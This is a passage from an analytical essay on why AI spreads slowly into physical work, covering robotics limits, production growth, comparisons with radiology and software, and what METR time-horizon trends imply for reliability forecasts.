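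Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. Whether a gripper can hold a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across the surface, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimeter can make the robot drop the glass. A network trained in simulation learns to rely on contacts that don't happen in reality.

Engineers narrow this gap by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match it. They also vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random, so that the network can't depend on any one setting and the real world looks like one more variation. A final round of training on the real machine corrects some of the remaining mismatch. Robots can also go slowly, which makes forces easier to manage and is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot moves gracefully only until it has to pick something up.

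Besides physics, unfamiliar conditions can make physical work harder for AI. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, one robot model's success rate fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent when conditions differed from those in its training.

Robots would also need less practice if they learned more from each attempt. Bagherieh and colleagues gave their system a folder for notes and code, then let it practice 42 simulated two-handed tasks, with at most 48 attempts at each. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26 to 84 percent. What one robot learns from physical attempts can be copied to others. In the simulated tasks, a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reached 20 percent with notes from its own practice and 43 percent with the stronger model's notes.

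### The computer on the machine

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 44 feet every second. Its computer has to detect a pedestrian and start braking within a fraction of a second, without relying on a network connection, and it has to run on the car's own power.

Tesla kept the power use of its 2019 self-driving computer below about 100 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centers to run large models, can draw 700 watts. If an electric car uses 5.5 kilowatts in city driving, a 100-watt computer adds less than 2 percent to its consumption, and a 1,000-watt one adds 18 percent. Robots have less energy to spare. Humanoids run for about 90 minutes to five hours on a charge, according to Modern Robotics' *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026).

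Robot models are small partly for this reason. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 from a language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and a separate part for movement with 860 million. The three versions of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* have 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters. If each parameter takes up one byte and a model must read all of them ten times a second, once for each decision, the largest Xiaomi model moves 105 gigabytes of data a second. A trillion-parameter model would move 10,000. Designers reduce this load by having the model plan a short sequence of movements at a time, so it doesn't have to run for every motor command.

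So far model size has mattered less than data. Xiaomi's success rate rose from 61 percent with the smallest model to 75 with the middle one and 79 with the largest, but its researchers concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck.

For general models like the one Apple used, though, the limit is severe. An average successful attempt took 280 seconds, of which the arm moved for 69 and the model reasoned for 211. If the system called the model about 35 times per task, as it did in simulation, each call took about six seconds, during which a car in town would travel 260 feet. The weakest of the 13 models that Bagherieh and colleagues tried in simulation succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts, and even that model has 35 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Xiaomi's largest.

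They cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. If speed improved equally fast, six seconds would become a tenth of a second in just under two years. But speed may not improve as fast as cost falls, because part of the saving comes from serving many customers at once, which doesn't help a single robot.

A robot can also use a remote computer. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other companies' robots over the internet. This would suit a robot that folds laundry, which can wait if the connection drops, but not a car in traffic.

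### Building the machines

Waymo fixed the school-bus fault in 3,067 cars within two weeks, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Acquiring 3,067 cars took years.

A factory that never expands can support only a limited fleet. If it builds $P$ cars a year and each lasts $L$ years on average, then after $t$ years there are about

$$F(t) = PL\left(1 - e^{-t/L}\right)$$

cars in use. With 20,000 cars a year and an average life of five years, the fleet reaches 63,000 after five years and can never exceed 100,000, because by then the whole output replaces worn-out cars. For the fleet to keep growing, production has to grow too.

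Humanoid production is growing very fast from a low base. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, or 66,000 a year, up 347 percent on the year before. If yearly production is $P$ now and multiplies by $g$ each year, the total built over the next $n$ years is

$$P\,(g + g^2 + \dots + g^n) = Pg\,\frac{g^n-1}{g-1}.$$

| Yearly growth in production | Years to build 10 million |
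|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (the recent rate) | about 3 |
| 2-fold | about 6 |
| 1.3-fold | about 14 |

The recent rate is unlikely to last, because a young industry can multiply its output by moving into existing factories but later has to build its own. Even the fastest rate in the table is slow compared with software, which can reach millions of people the week it comes out.

Waymo's fleet has a little more than doubled in about a year. It drives roughly one in every 15,000 miles driven on American roads, so if it kept doubling every year, it would need between ten and eleven years to reach one in ten.

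Production affects how quickly a working technology spreads, but it can't explain why driverless taxis came late, since Waymo took only a small part of the vehicles covered by its 2018 deals.

Better software can also make existing machines more useful. Rivière and Denain report that Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, most with little autonomy, and the arm in Apple's trials was a standard model. Musk's 2019 promise depended on this idea, since new software was supposed to turn cars that Tesla's customers already owned into robotaxis. AI on a computer needs factories too, for chips and data centers, but one chip can serve many customers in an hour, while a robot can work in only one kitchen at a time.

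### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain judged robots by what they had done without human control, task by task, as of February 2026. These are some of the best results they found:

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | over 99% | close to equal |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | about 60% |
| Sorting packages for an hour (a humanoid) | about 95% | about a quarter |
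| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | about a fifth for simple items |
| Folding jeans and other harder items | 75% | a tenth or less for jeans |
| Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as using a key | about 52% | about a fifth for the key |
| Cooking a meal or assembling flat-pack furniture | only parts of the task attempted | |

Companies had put only the first two kinds of work into regular commercial use, and the items customers sent for folding were mostly towels and napkins. Robots succeeded less often when objects were harder to handle or tasks had more steps. Most demonstrations showed a robot trained for one task in one place, and the paper describes the lack of transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck. It treats speed as a smaller concern, because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

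Two months later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported better transfer. A robot was told to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. It completed part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The model also folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data, succeeding about as often as experienced human operators did on their first try with that robot.

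Humanoids are less capable than their videos suggest. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Atlas or Agility Robotics' Digit could handle any staircase or doorway, Agility's Jonathan Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved either. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes robot cameras, said in June that most humanoids people see are remotely controlled or follow very specific paths and chores (Dunya News, *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, 2026). Newman warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. He also notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that no robot hand yet matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.

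Progress on benchmarks has been extremely fast. In July 2026 Xiaomi's model raised the record success rate on RoboDojo, the set of 42 two-handed tasks, from 8.8 to 13.9 percent. By early November the top entry on the public leaderboard had reached 68.9 percent, and Apple's system reached 84.1 percent after practice. All these results are from simulation, and scores that rise this quickly may partly reflect developers learning the benchmark's quirks.

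Other benchmarks leave more room for improvement. In *OpenRUA* (2026), general AI agents did about as well on unfamiliar kinds of multi-step kitchen tasks as on familiar ones, but succeeded only 28 and 26 percent of the time. Xiaomi's robot-trained model succeeded 57 percent of the time on familiar kinds and 32 percent on unfamiliar ones.

### Which limits shrink as models improve

Bagherieh and colleagues isolated the effect of the AI model by keeping the rest of their system fixed. On 120 simulated tasks, success rose from 35 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 83 percent with Opus 5.5, a model about a year newer, without a better arm or robot demonstrations. The limits set by planning, perception and the shortage of demonstrations therefore ease as AI in general improves.

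Better models can make up for worse sensors. Without depth measurements or camera calibration, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 76 percent of the tasks because it worked out the missing geometry by comparing images. The success rate of the weaker Haiku 5.5 fell from 52 to 11 percent. Ready-made grasping routines helped the weakest models but hindered the strongest, which did better when they could see and correct each mistake.

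Force and touch will probably improve more slowly, since they need new sensors and hands as well as better models. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, disagrees about the hardware. He told Quanta Magazine that today's robots are already "incredibly capable" when a person controls them remotely. If he is right, existing robots could do much more with better control software.

Better models do the least to reduce the time it takes to move, recharge, repair and build a machine. If the reasoning in Apple's trials had been instant, an average success would still have taken 69 seconds, and proving a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still have taken 24 days of arm time. AI may eventually design better motors and run the factories, but making and delivering each robot will still take time, which slows the spread of robots more than it delays the first useful ones.

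## Physical setting or cost of error: a comparison of deployments

Driverless cars alone can't show whether physical work slows the deployment of AI, because they are dangerous as well as physical. A robot that drops a towel does no harm, while a car that misjudges a pedestrian may kill her. Separating the two obstacles requires cases that have only one of them: machines that move things but can do little harm, and software that moves nothing but makes harmful mistakes.

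### What to expect in each cell

If the physical setting is the main obstacle, AI should spread slowly in all physical work and quickly in all digital work, however serious the mistakes. If the main obstacle is how serious mistakes are, AI should spread quickly where they are minor and slowly where they are serious, in both physical and digital work.

| | Cheap errors | Costly errors |
|---|---|---|
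| **Physical work** | Slow if the setting is the obstacle, fast if the cost is | Slow either way |
| **Digital work** | Fast either way | Fast if the setting is the obstacle, slow if the cost is |

Driverless cars and writing assistants fit both explanations, so only the other two cases can distinguish between them: physical systems whose errors do little harm, and non-physical systems whose errors do serious harm. If both obstacles matter, delays in those cases should fall between those for writing assistants and driverless cars.

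A deployment is "fast" here if only a few years pass between a convincing demonstration and routine use in which nobody checks each result before it takes effect. The number of users is a looser measure, because many people use AI but check everything it produces.

Whether an error is cheap depends on what the automation saves. Say a machine saves an amount $s$ per task, an error costs $C$, and human workers make errors at a rate $p_h$. Replacing them pays as long as the machine's error rate $p$ satisfies

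$$p < p_h + \frac{s}{C}.$$

A delivery robot that saves $5 a trip over a courier breaks even if it loses 25 more $20 meals per 100 trips than the courier does. If each error costs $500,000 instead, the robot breaks even at only one extra error per 100,000 trips.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy has given the best-known account of why deployment takes so long when errors are dangerous. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, why self-driving had taken a decade. Karpathy recalled a basically perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in a car from the project that became Waymo. He thought then that the product was very close.

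That ride was weaker evidence than it seemed. In 2015 the company's cars drove about 1,250 miles per disengagement, so more than 99% of ten-mile rides would have had none, even though the cars were years from being ready.

Karpathy calls what came next a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has its second, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He guesses that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, a task that needs 99 percent reliability is ready about two years after a 90 percent demonstration, and one that needs 99.999 percent is ready after seven to ten years. Seven to ten years from 2014 is 2021 to 2024, close to when Waymo opened its first three cities.

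The match is partly luck, because the number of nines depends on what counts as one attempt. A car that fails once in 100,000 miles has five nines per mile but four per ten-mile ride. The idea that each nine takes equal work also seems to conflict with a long tail of faults, in which every tenfold gain takes many times more miles. Both can be true if a company's fleet and simulations grow fast enough to supply those miles.

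Karpathy applies the same rule to software. A program that someone writes with AI for fun can fail harmlessly, but a mistake in production code can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He considers the possible damage "almost unbounded" and worse than in driving.

Patel raised two objections. The first was that self-driving teams spent years on basic perception and common sense, which new AI products now get from general models, so entering a new line of work might be more like opening in another city than starting from scratch. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought those models still had many gaps. The second was that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed completely, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." He therefore sees both the physical setting and the cost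 of error as obstacles.

### Robots that can do little harm

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had a million warehouse robots by 2025, which is fast for physical machinery. But most of them follow set routes across floors where people don't walk.

Picking mixed items out of a bin is a fairer test of AI. At Amazon's first picking contest, in 2015, the best robot handled about 30 items an hour, compared with roughly 400 for a person. By early 2026, the best commercial picking robots that Rivière and Denain found were close to human speed. Closing the gap took about ten years, even though the worst result of a mistake was usually a dropped box.

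Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, makes six-wheeled robots that deliver groceries and takeaway meals along public sidewalks. It began commercial service in the English town of Milton Keynes in 2018, reported its millionth delivery in January 2021 and had made eight million by April 2025. Its robot weighs about 35 kilograms and travels at no more than 6 kilometers per hour, so its kinetic energy is at most about 49 joules. A 2,200-kilogram car at 30 miles per hour has about 198,000 joules, roughly 4,000 times as much. When the robot's software can't handle a situation, the robot can also stop and wait for a person to help it remotely.

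Starship went from founding to public service in four years, while Google's car project, now Waymo, took eleven. This is the best evidence in the comparison that physical AI launches sooner when its errors do less harm, but it doesn't show that such systems grow faster afterward. Waymo now provides half a million rides a week, a rate at which it would match Starship's first eight million deliveries in 16 weeks. People will pay much more for a ride across town than for a slow food delivery.

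The poor performance of household robots is hard to explain by the cost of error. Folding jeans requires no permit, and a badly folded pair harms no one, yet robots still fold them far more slowly than people do and often fail.

### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He found it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Radiology looked like an ideal target because the input is a digital image and the output is a written finding. A year later, CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and it can classify a scan in under a second.

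The ten years have now passed. The number of practicing radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay in 2025 was $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the survey.

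Hinton has since explained that he was speaking only about image analysis. Even there, models with good benchmark scores have often performed worse at a new hospital. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's scans, and one radiologist described a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

Employment is a poor measure of how far AI has spread, however, because radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time reading scans. If AI did all the reading instantly, the same staff could handle at most $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$ times as much work. Caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, and at that pace they would use up the whole gain in about 14 years, since $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$. The 36 percent is probably too low for a typical radiologist, because the study's total included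 teaching, hands-on procedures and meals. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a task-based model from December 2025, also found job losses unlikely within five years because the volume of imaging keeps rising.

How radiologists use AI is more informative. About 48 percent of them used it at all in 2024. In Britain, three quarters of radiology departments used it in 2025, up from 69 percent the year before, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. Departments most often use it to mark features for a doctor to look at (58 percent), and only 11 percent have it draft reports. The American market is no closer to working without a doctor. Aidoc's software for drafting full reports was still investigational on November 30, 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

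IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few products that work without a doctor reading the image. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils a picture, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. Its seller compensates the clinic for damages from a wrong result if the clinic followed the label. Waymo removed the human check in the same way, with a narrow operating domain, a safe way to stop when the system can't continue, and a company that accepts the liability.

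### Writing, code and freelance projects

Under either explanation, AI should spread quickly in digital work where errors do little harm, and it has. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. In a Stack Overflow survey, 62 percent of programmers said they already used AI for coding. Software also makes 94 percent of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram, where staff can restore a wrongly removed photo.

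In freelance work, an AI agent can be useful even when its reliability is low. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

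A car that completed 41 percent of its trips would be worthless, but a client can throw away a bad logo. Suppose the client tries the AI first and hires a person only if the result is no good. If the AI succeeds with probability $q$, the freelancer charges $H$, and running the AI and checking its work costs $k$, then trying it first saves money whenever

$$k < qH.$$

In 2025, that meant $k$ had to be less than 2.5 percent of the freelancer's fee, and checking the work could easily cost more than that by itself. Now $k$ can be as much as 41 percent of the fee. This assumes that the client can recognize bad work, which is easier for a logo than for a tax return.

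By Karpathy's count, 41.3 percent isn't yet the first nine, so the steep rise doesn't contradict his claim that each nine takes equal work. In the same interview he expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern, and the rise does make that estimate look too long. Still, the index measures what agents can do, and clients may be much slower to hire them.

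| Deployment | Setting and errors | Starting point | Work with no human check on each result | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item picking | Physical, cheap | Contest in 2015 | Near human speed by early 2026 | Regular commercial use |
| Starship | Physical, cheap | Company founded in 2014 | 2018 | 8 million deliveries by April 2025 |
| Driverless taxis | Physical, costly | Near-perfect ride in about 2014 | 2020 | 15 cities |
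| Radiology | Digital, costly | CheXNet in 2017 | Narrow exceptions such as IDx-DR | Three quarters of British departments, with doctors |
| Writing assistants | Digital, cheap | ChatGPT in late 2022 | Up to the user from the start | 40% of American adults by August 2024 |

Radiology doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is simply harder to deploy in physical settings than in digital ones. Doctors still read almost every scan nine years after CheXNet, while driverless taxis opened to the public six years after Karpathy's ride.

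### Does AI spread slowly wherever safety is critical?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize this pattern. They expect adoption to remain slow wherever errors have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 applications that predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found mostly decades-old statistical methods and no modern ones. A major reason, they argue, is that developers can't anticipate everything that may go wrong with a complex model.

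One example is a tool from the medical-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the model had learned from doctors' suspicions of the condition it was supposed to predict.

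The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through a loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but that loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and his colleagues. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot immediately. They cite one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

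Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that most work in high-risk fields is mundane. A doctor who uses AI to transcribe dictated notes counts as a user. In surveys by the American Medical Association, only 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The association's later *Physician AI Sentiment Report* gives Alexander's side some support, since the share of doctors with at least one use of AI in their practice rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2026, but these doctors still make the decisions.

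The boldest users seem to set the pace of adoption when nobody can stop them. A doctor needs no approval to ask a chatbot a question in private. A driverless fleet needs permission in California, and Cruise, which expanded boldly, lost it after one accident. Automated trading, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention themselves, is harder for them to explain. Programs were already trading at high speed by 2010, when they probably contributed to a sudden market crash, and new curbs came afterwards. Errors were costly in trading too, but people other than the traders bore much of the cost.

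Alexander and his colleagues also reject the idea that learning to drive naturally takes two decades, since teenagers learn in a few months. They are right about learning, but a teenager doesn't have to prove as much. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because millions of similar drivers have a known record, while a new kind of driver has no such record. Alexander and his colleagues concede in the same essay that robots and factories face more barriers than software.

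### Other differences between the cases

The cells differ in more than physical setting and cost of error. Some of the physical deployments also have the advantage of a closed space. Driverless haul trucks from Komatsu, far heavier than any taxi, have worked in a Chilean copper mine since 2008, twelve years before Waymo opened in Phoenix. The mine could keep people out of the trucks' way. A closed space can't explain Starship's early start, because its robots share the sidewalk with the public.

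Human checking matters more. A radiology report or a change to a program usually has no effect until somebody signs or releases it, so a person has time to catch a serious error before it does harm. A safety driver has a second or two. Part of the apparent difference between physical and digital work comes from the time between a mistake and its effect.

Curtis Langlotz, who directs a medical-imaging center at Stanford, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are false. The software can also make them less careful. In a 2004 trial described by Works in Progress, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent.

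Those early mammogram aids also show that fast adoption doesn't prove a technology works. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began covering them in 2001 and paid doctors $7 extra for each screening. By 2010, doctors used computer aids on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

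Professional rules are the most serious problem for the radiology case. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Developers who retrain an approved model need a new approval, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that such barriers make radiology a special case. This argument has some merit, because radiology has no equivalent of Arizona, where driverless cars could spread without a strict permit process. But the rules depend partly on the cost of error. The Food and Drug Administration demands more of software that works alone because one hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

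High wages don't explain the observed order of automation, since they would have favored replacing radiologists long before couriers. But radiologists earn much less per decision than their salaries suggest. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. At 175 studies a shift and an assumed 220 shifts a year, a salary of $571,000 comes to about $15 per study. If a serious miss costs $500,000, replacing him with software would stop saving money once the software made about one more serious miss than he did in every 33,000 studies.

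### How much so few cases can decide

Suppose each explanation correctly predicts any given case 80 percent of the time, and the two make opposite predictions in the informative cells of the table. Starship's early start and radiology's slowness then favor the cost of error by $(0.8/0.2)^2$, or 16 to 1. Adding item picking and household robots, which were slow even though their errors do little harm, brings the odds back to even. The result therefore depends on who chooses the cases. Radiology, for example, is famous mainly because Hinton's forecast failed.

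Comparisons within one kind of work are more reliable because fewer other things differ. In 2019, Tesla's customers were already using Autopilot, while Waymo had not yet opened its driverless service. The physical task was similar, but Tesla relied on the human driver to catch the software's mistakes. Similarly, in radiology, most British departments use software that assists radiologists, but hardly anyone uses software that works alone. Both comparisons suggest that the consequences of uncaught errors delay deployment, whether the work is physical or digital.

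The reverse comparison changes the physical setting and keeps errors easy to fix. A bad paragraph and a badly folded shirt take about the same effort to correct, but hundreds of millions of people have software that writes and almost nobody has a robot that folds. The physical setting explains this difference, because limits in data, practice and hardware hold robots back.

For cars, the dates give only a rough division of the delay. Google's project took about five years to give Karpathy a near-perfect ride and another six to carry the public without a driver. Most of the first five years went into making a car drive at all. The cost of error probably explains much of the next six, but engineers were also still improving the cars' driving then, and nobody has measured how much of the time each took.

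## What the driving record implies for other AI forecasts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart whose points fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when AI will be able to do a particular job, as they did with disengagement rates. METR's measure is much better defined than a disengagement, and every model attempts the same tasks. But people use the chart to forecast when AI will run research projects or replace office workers, and that work is very different from the tasks METR tests.

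### Time horizons in software and driving

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

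$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task of length $t$, and $h$ is its 50 percent horizon. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's average value of about 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to other kinds of work, mostly by reanalyzing published benchmark scores. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system grew much more slowly, doubling in about 20 months.

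For Tesla, METR used a website that pools owners' survey answers with records from two tracking apps. It took the average distance between disengagements for each software version, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted miles to hours at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. An hour without a disengagement counted as success at a one-hour task. If failures come at a constant rate, once every $k$ hours on average, the chance of lasting $t$ hours is $e^{-t/k}$, which falls to one half at

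$$t = k\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,k.$$

A version that averaged 200 miles between disengagements, with half of those miles in the city, would have driven for an average of five hours before each disengagement and would have a horizon of three and a half hours.

Multiplying by $\ln 2$ changes the horizon but not its doubling time, so the Tesla trend is a trend in miles per disengagement and has the same weaknesses as California's. METR notes that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. A bigger problem, in METR's view, is that Waymo, which was probably far ahead, doesn't publish the data METR needs. Waymo had reported thousands of miles between interventions for years, but METR was unsure how to interpret those figures.

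California's reports suggest that better data might not have helped. Between 2016 and 2025, Waymo's miles per disengagement had a doubling time of nearly five years, so METR's method would have shown Waymo improving much more slowly than Tesla, even though Waymo opened to the public in those years.

METR also measured driving differently from software. It used records of everyday use for driving and benchmarks for every other domain. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work because their tasks are inexpensive to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Some of the gap between 20 months and two to six months may therefore come from the measurement rather than from driving itself.

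### Both trends in late 2026

The software trend has sped up. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time of the task horizon at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 24 times the roughly 100-minute horizon of the best models in METR's 2025 comparison.

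If the miles between disengagements for Tesla's system kept doubling every 20 months, they grew about 1.8-fold from July 2025 to December 2026. Tesla also took the safety monitors out of its Austin taxis in that period, which a 1.8-fold gain can't explain. The taxis work in one city with help from remote staff, whereas METR's figure comes from owners driving wherever they like.

In software, AI progress has recently been faster than the trend line predicted. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, METR's estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The horizon of a work week that METR reported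 in November is at the edge of her range. Her error was in the opposite direction from that of the fastest forecasts for cars.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he treated the human completion times, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts a forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

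The choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models' horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in the revised set had measured human times. In March, a correction to the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

A deeper problem is that equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the growth from GPT-4's four minutes to an hour in early 2025 less impressive than it looks. The growth since then is less affected,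 because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

### From half the time to 99.9 percent

A 50 percent horizon is a strange basis for deciding whether to let a machine work alone. To find the horizon at a higher reliability, a forecaster needs a model of how failures occur. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple one, in which AI agents fail at a constant rate, like radioactive atoms with a half-life. This would follow if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole. If $h$ is the half-life, the chance of success is $2^{-t/h}$, and the longest task a system completes with reliability $r$ is

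$$t_r = h\log_2\frac{1}{r}.$$

A system with a one-hour horizon can do tasks of about $3{,}600 \times 0.00144 \approx 5$ seconds with 99.9 percent reliability. Its horizon would have to grow by a factor of 693, or about $\log_2 693 \approx 9.4$ doublings, before it could do hour-long tasks that reliably.

| Reliability required | A one-hour horizon shrinks to | Wait at a 3.6-month doubling | At 7 months | At 20 months |
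|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 6 months | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 10 years |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 16 years |
| 99.99% | half a second | 3.8 years | 7.4 years | 21 years |

Driving is near the bottom of the table. At 30 miles per hour, one crash per 165,000 miles is one per 5,500 hours, or about 99.98 percent reliability per hour. If every failure were a crash, a car's one-hour half-life would have to double about 12 times to match that. This would take 7 years if it doubled every 7 months, but 20 years at Tesla's pace. So a forecaster who saw from the start that the cars were improving exponentially could still be wrong by a decade if they used another field's doubling time.

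These waits depend on the assumption that horizons grow equally fast at every level of reliability. METR expects this because its 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed similar trends. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, and measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### When the failure rate isn't constant

METR's results don't fit a constant failure rate very well. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. With a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be 44 minutes. The mismatch was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its 50 percent horizon at 14.5 hours. With a constant rate, its 80 percent horizon would be 4 hours 40 minutes, but the measured figure was 1 hour 3 minutes.

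Much of a model's failure depends on the task rather than on luck. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each attempt were a coin toss, the model would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

For anyone who wants high reliability across all tasks, this is bad news. METR's curve allows for the spread between easy and hard tasks, and with $\beta$ at 0.6 it puts the 99.9 percent horizon about 2,900 times below the 50 percent one, where the constant rate gives 693. One hour becomes 1.2 seconds, and closing the gap takes 6.7 years at a 7-month doubling or 19 years at a 20-month one. (Extending either curve that far is guesswork. Ho (2025), in *Where’s my ten minute AGI?*, reached a 99 percent horizon of under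 a minute from a one-hour horizon by the same kind of extrapolation, and noted that METR considers such extremes unreliable.)

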